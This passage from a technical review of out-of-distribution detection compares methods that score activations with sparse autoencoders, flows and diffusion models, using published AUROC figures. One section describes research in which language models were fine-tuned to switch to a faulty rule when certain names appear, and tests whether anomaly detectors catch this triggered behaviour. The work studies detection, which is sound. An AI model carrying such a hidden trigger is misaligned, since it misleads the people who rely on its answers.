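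This is a useful defence, but weak evidence about familiarity. All the prompts came from one collection, and only the features themselves indicate that the successful prompts are further from Llama's training data. The fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter either, because moving activations towards those that precede a refusal should produce more refusals whether or not the original activations were unusual.

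### Scoring the code and discarding the loss

Two groups that trained SAEs on image classifiers in 2026 did not use reconstruction error to score images. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) say so explicitly in *Sparsity as a Key*. For each class, they average the SAE's feature activations over ID images. To score a test image, they take the average for its predicted class and keep the 15% of features that are strongest in it. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test image's distribution of activation over those features and the class average's. An OOD image often activates the right features for its predicted class, but activates them more evenly.

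In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on each of several layers and keep only the encoders. Their score is the cosine similarity between the image's code and the average code of the predicted class, averaged over layers. They argue that later layers lose information about some kinds of shift. Textures and corrupted photographs, for example, were easier to detect in earlier layers.

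For each metric, the table compares both scores with the best result from any other method in the same experiment. All values are averages in per cent.

| Experiment | Classifier | ID data | AUROC | Best other AUROC | FPR95 | Best other FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmacharya and colleagues | ViT | ImageNet-1K | 92.4 | 89.4 | 26.4 | 33.9 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 89.6 | 89.3 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
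| Oh and colleagues | ViT | ImageNet-1K | 87.3 | 87.6 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| Oh and colleagues | ViT | CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 45.4 | 40.2 |

The two groups average their results over different OOD datasets. On the five that both used with ViT, Karmacharya and colleagues' score averages 88.9 in AUROC and 38.8 in FPR95, slightly better than Oh and colleagues' 87.3 and 41.0. For a third classifier, Swin, Oh and colleagues publish two tables with conflicting results. Their score has the lowest FPR95 of all the methods in one table, but two methods do better in the other.

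Detection performance depends a good deal on how the codes are compared. Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked best of the measures they tried, but in Oh and colleagues' setup its AUROC was 81.4, six points below that of the divergence.

An SAE's code might reveal an unusual combination of features that does not show up in the reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE has one feature for fur and another for wheels, with perpendicular directions, and an image activates both at strength 1. The decoder adds the two directions and rebuilds the activation perfectly, so the error is zero even if no training image had both. But if the average code of the predicted class contains only fur, its cosine similarity with the image's code is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ instead of 1. Conversely, a part of an activation that is perpendicular to every direction in the dictionary may leave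 the code unchanged and appear only in the error.

Neither group compared its method with SAE reconstruction error, so their results show that codes work but not that they work better than the loss. The closest comparison is ViM, which uses the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation. That part is exactly what the best linear autoencoder with the same number of directions fails to reconstruct. ViM also uses the classifier's outputs, so it doesn't test reconstruction error alone, but it had the best result among the other methods in both the ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 rows of the table. This suggests that reconstruction error on activations is worth testing.

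The two approaches also use different kinds of SAE. Oh and colleagues and Karmacharya and colleagues use "top-k" SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest features and set the rest to zero. Oh and colleagues object that an SAE with a sparsity penalty may respond to a novel image with weak activity in many features, which blurs its code. Suresh and colleagues treat that spread as their main evidence of OOD input and avoid top-k SAEs because these fix the number of active features in advance. If an activation needs more than $k$ features, whatever a top-k SAE leaves out becomes reconstruction error, so a top-k SAE would be the more natural choice for testing that error by itself.

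### Density and anomaly detection on activations

The second model can also be a diffusion model or a flow. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) trains a diffusion model on the features of a network that labels every region of a road scene. The method depends on the denoiser failing on features it has not learned, which works only if it processes each location's feature vector separately. Neighbouring vectors are so strongly correlated that a denoiser with access to them can use them to remove the noise even when the input is anomalous. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same shortcut in flows trained on pixels.

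Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of scores on language model activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They trained the detectors on activations from easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two groups on hard questions with names the detectors had not seen.

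No detector worked on every model and task. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC for Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on five other tasks. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups, so there was little to detect. On the other two, judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, it had learned to do so, but detection was still close to chance.

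Of the scores Johnston and colleagues tested on Llama, a normalizing flow's density was the most like a training loss and performed worst, with a mean AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs reached 0.737, about the same as on the raw activations (0.741). On addition, the density scored 0.475 and the distance 0.994. Counting SAE features that had never been active on the detector's training examples also gave a mean of 0.737. Johnston and colleagues did not test SAE reconstruction error.

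This comparison is unfair to density. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the base model's activations, before fine-tuning, but fitted the Mahalanobis distance to the correct answers that served as ID data. The density could therefore measure only how typical an activation was for the base model. Token loss had the same disadvantage in Saghir's experiment, where the language model had not been trained on the ID texts.

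### Unfamiliar to which model?

In the arithmetic tasks, several detectors reached an AUROC of 1.000 on prompts that called for the faulty rule. The language models had trained on many such prompts, but the detectors had not. A detector's score thus depends on its own training data, and the detector can flag a state that the language model has learned thoroughly.

The reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on the SAE's own training data as well as the subject model's. Suppose the subject model is trained on stories and Shakespeare, but the SAE is trained only on activations from the stories. The SAE may reconstruct the activations for Shakespeare badly even though the subject model predicts Shakespeare well. If the subject model is instead trained only on stories and the SAE on activations from both, the loss on Shakespeare may be low even though the subject model was not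 trained on it. The SAE's loss can therefore indicate whether text is out of distribution for the subject model only if the two training sets match.

In the TinyStories experiment, the language model and the model trained on its activations learned from matching data. Typos were new to both, so the experiment cannot show whether the energy rose because they were new to one model or to the other. For Llama, the data do not match. Goodfire trained its SAE on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations that is far narrower than Llama's own training data. A legal contract could have a high reconstruction error just because people seldom paste contracts into chats.

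An SAE's error also has a part that depends on how hard an activation is to rebuild. Take an SAE with no bias ($b = 0$) and multiply an activation by a positive number $c$. The code and the reconstruction are then also multiplied by $c$, so the error becomes

$$\|cx - c\hat{x}\|^2 = c^2\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2.$$

Halving an activation's length cuts its error to a quarter. OOD texts that produce short activations could therefore have lower errors than ID texts, much as the plain grey image had a lower loss than any photograph. Dividing the error by $\|x\|^2$ would remove this effect, but activations along directions the SAE reconstructs well would still have an advantage. Suresh and colleagues cite work by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark on the origins of SAE error, but their experiments do not separate error caused by the SAE's limits from error caused by text unlike the subject model's training data.

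Their choice of texts makes it harder to separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. Modern poetry, Shakespeare and text with typos are all less predictable than the very simple language of TinyStories, so both effects should raise the score, as they did for flows trained on house numbers and tested on photographs. An inversion is more likely with a subject model and SAE trained on Shakespeare and tested on children's stories, but Suresh and colleagues do not report that test.
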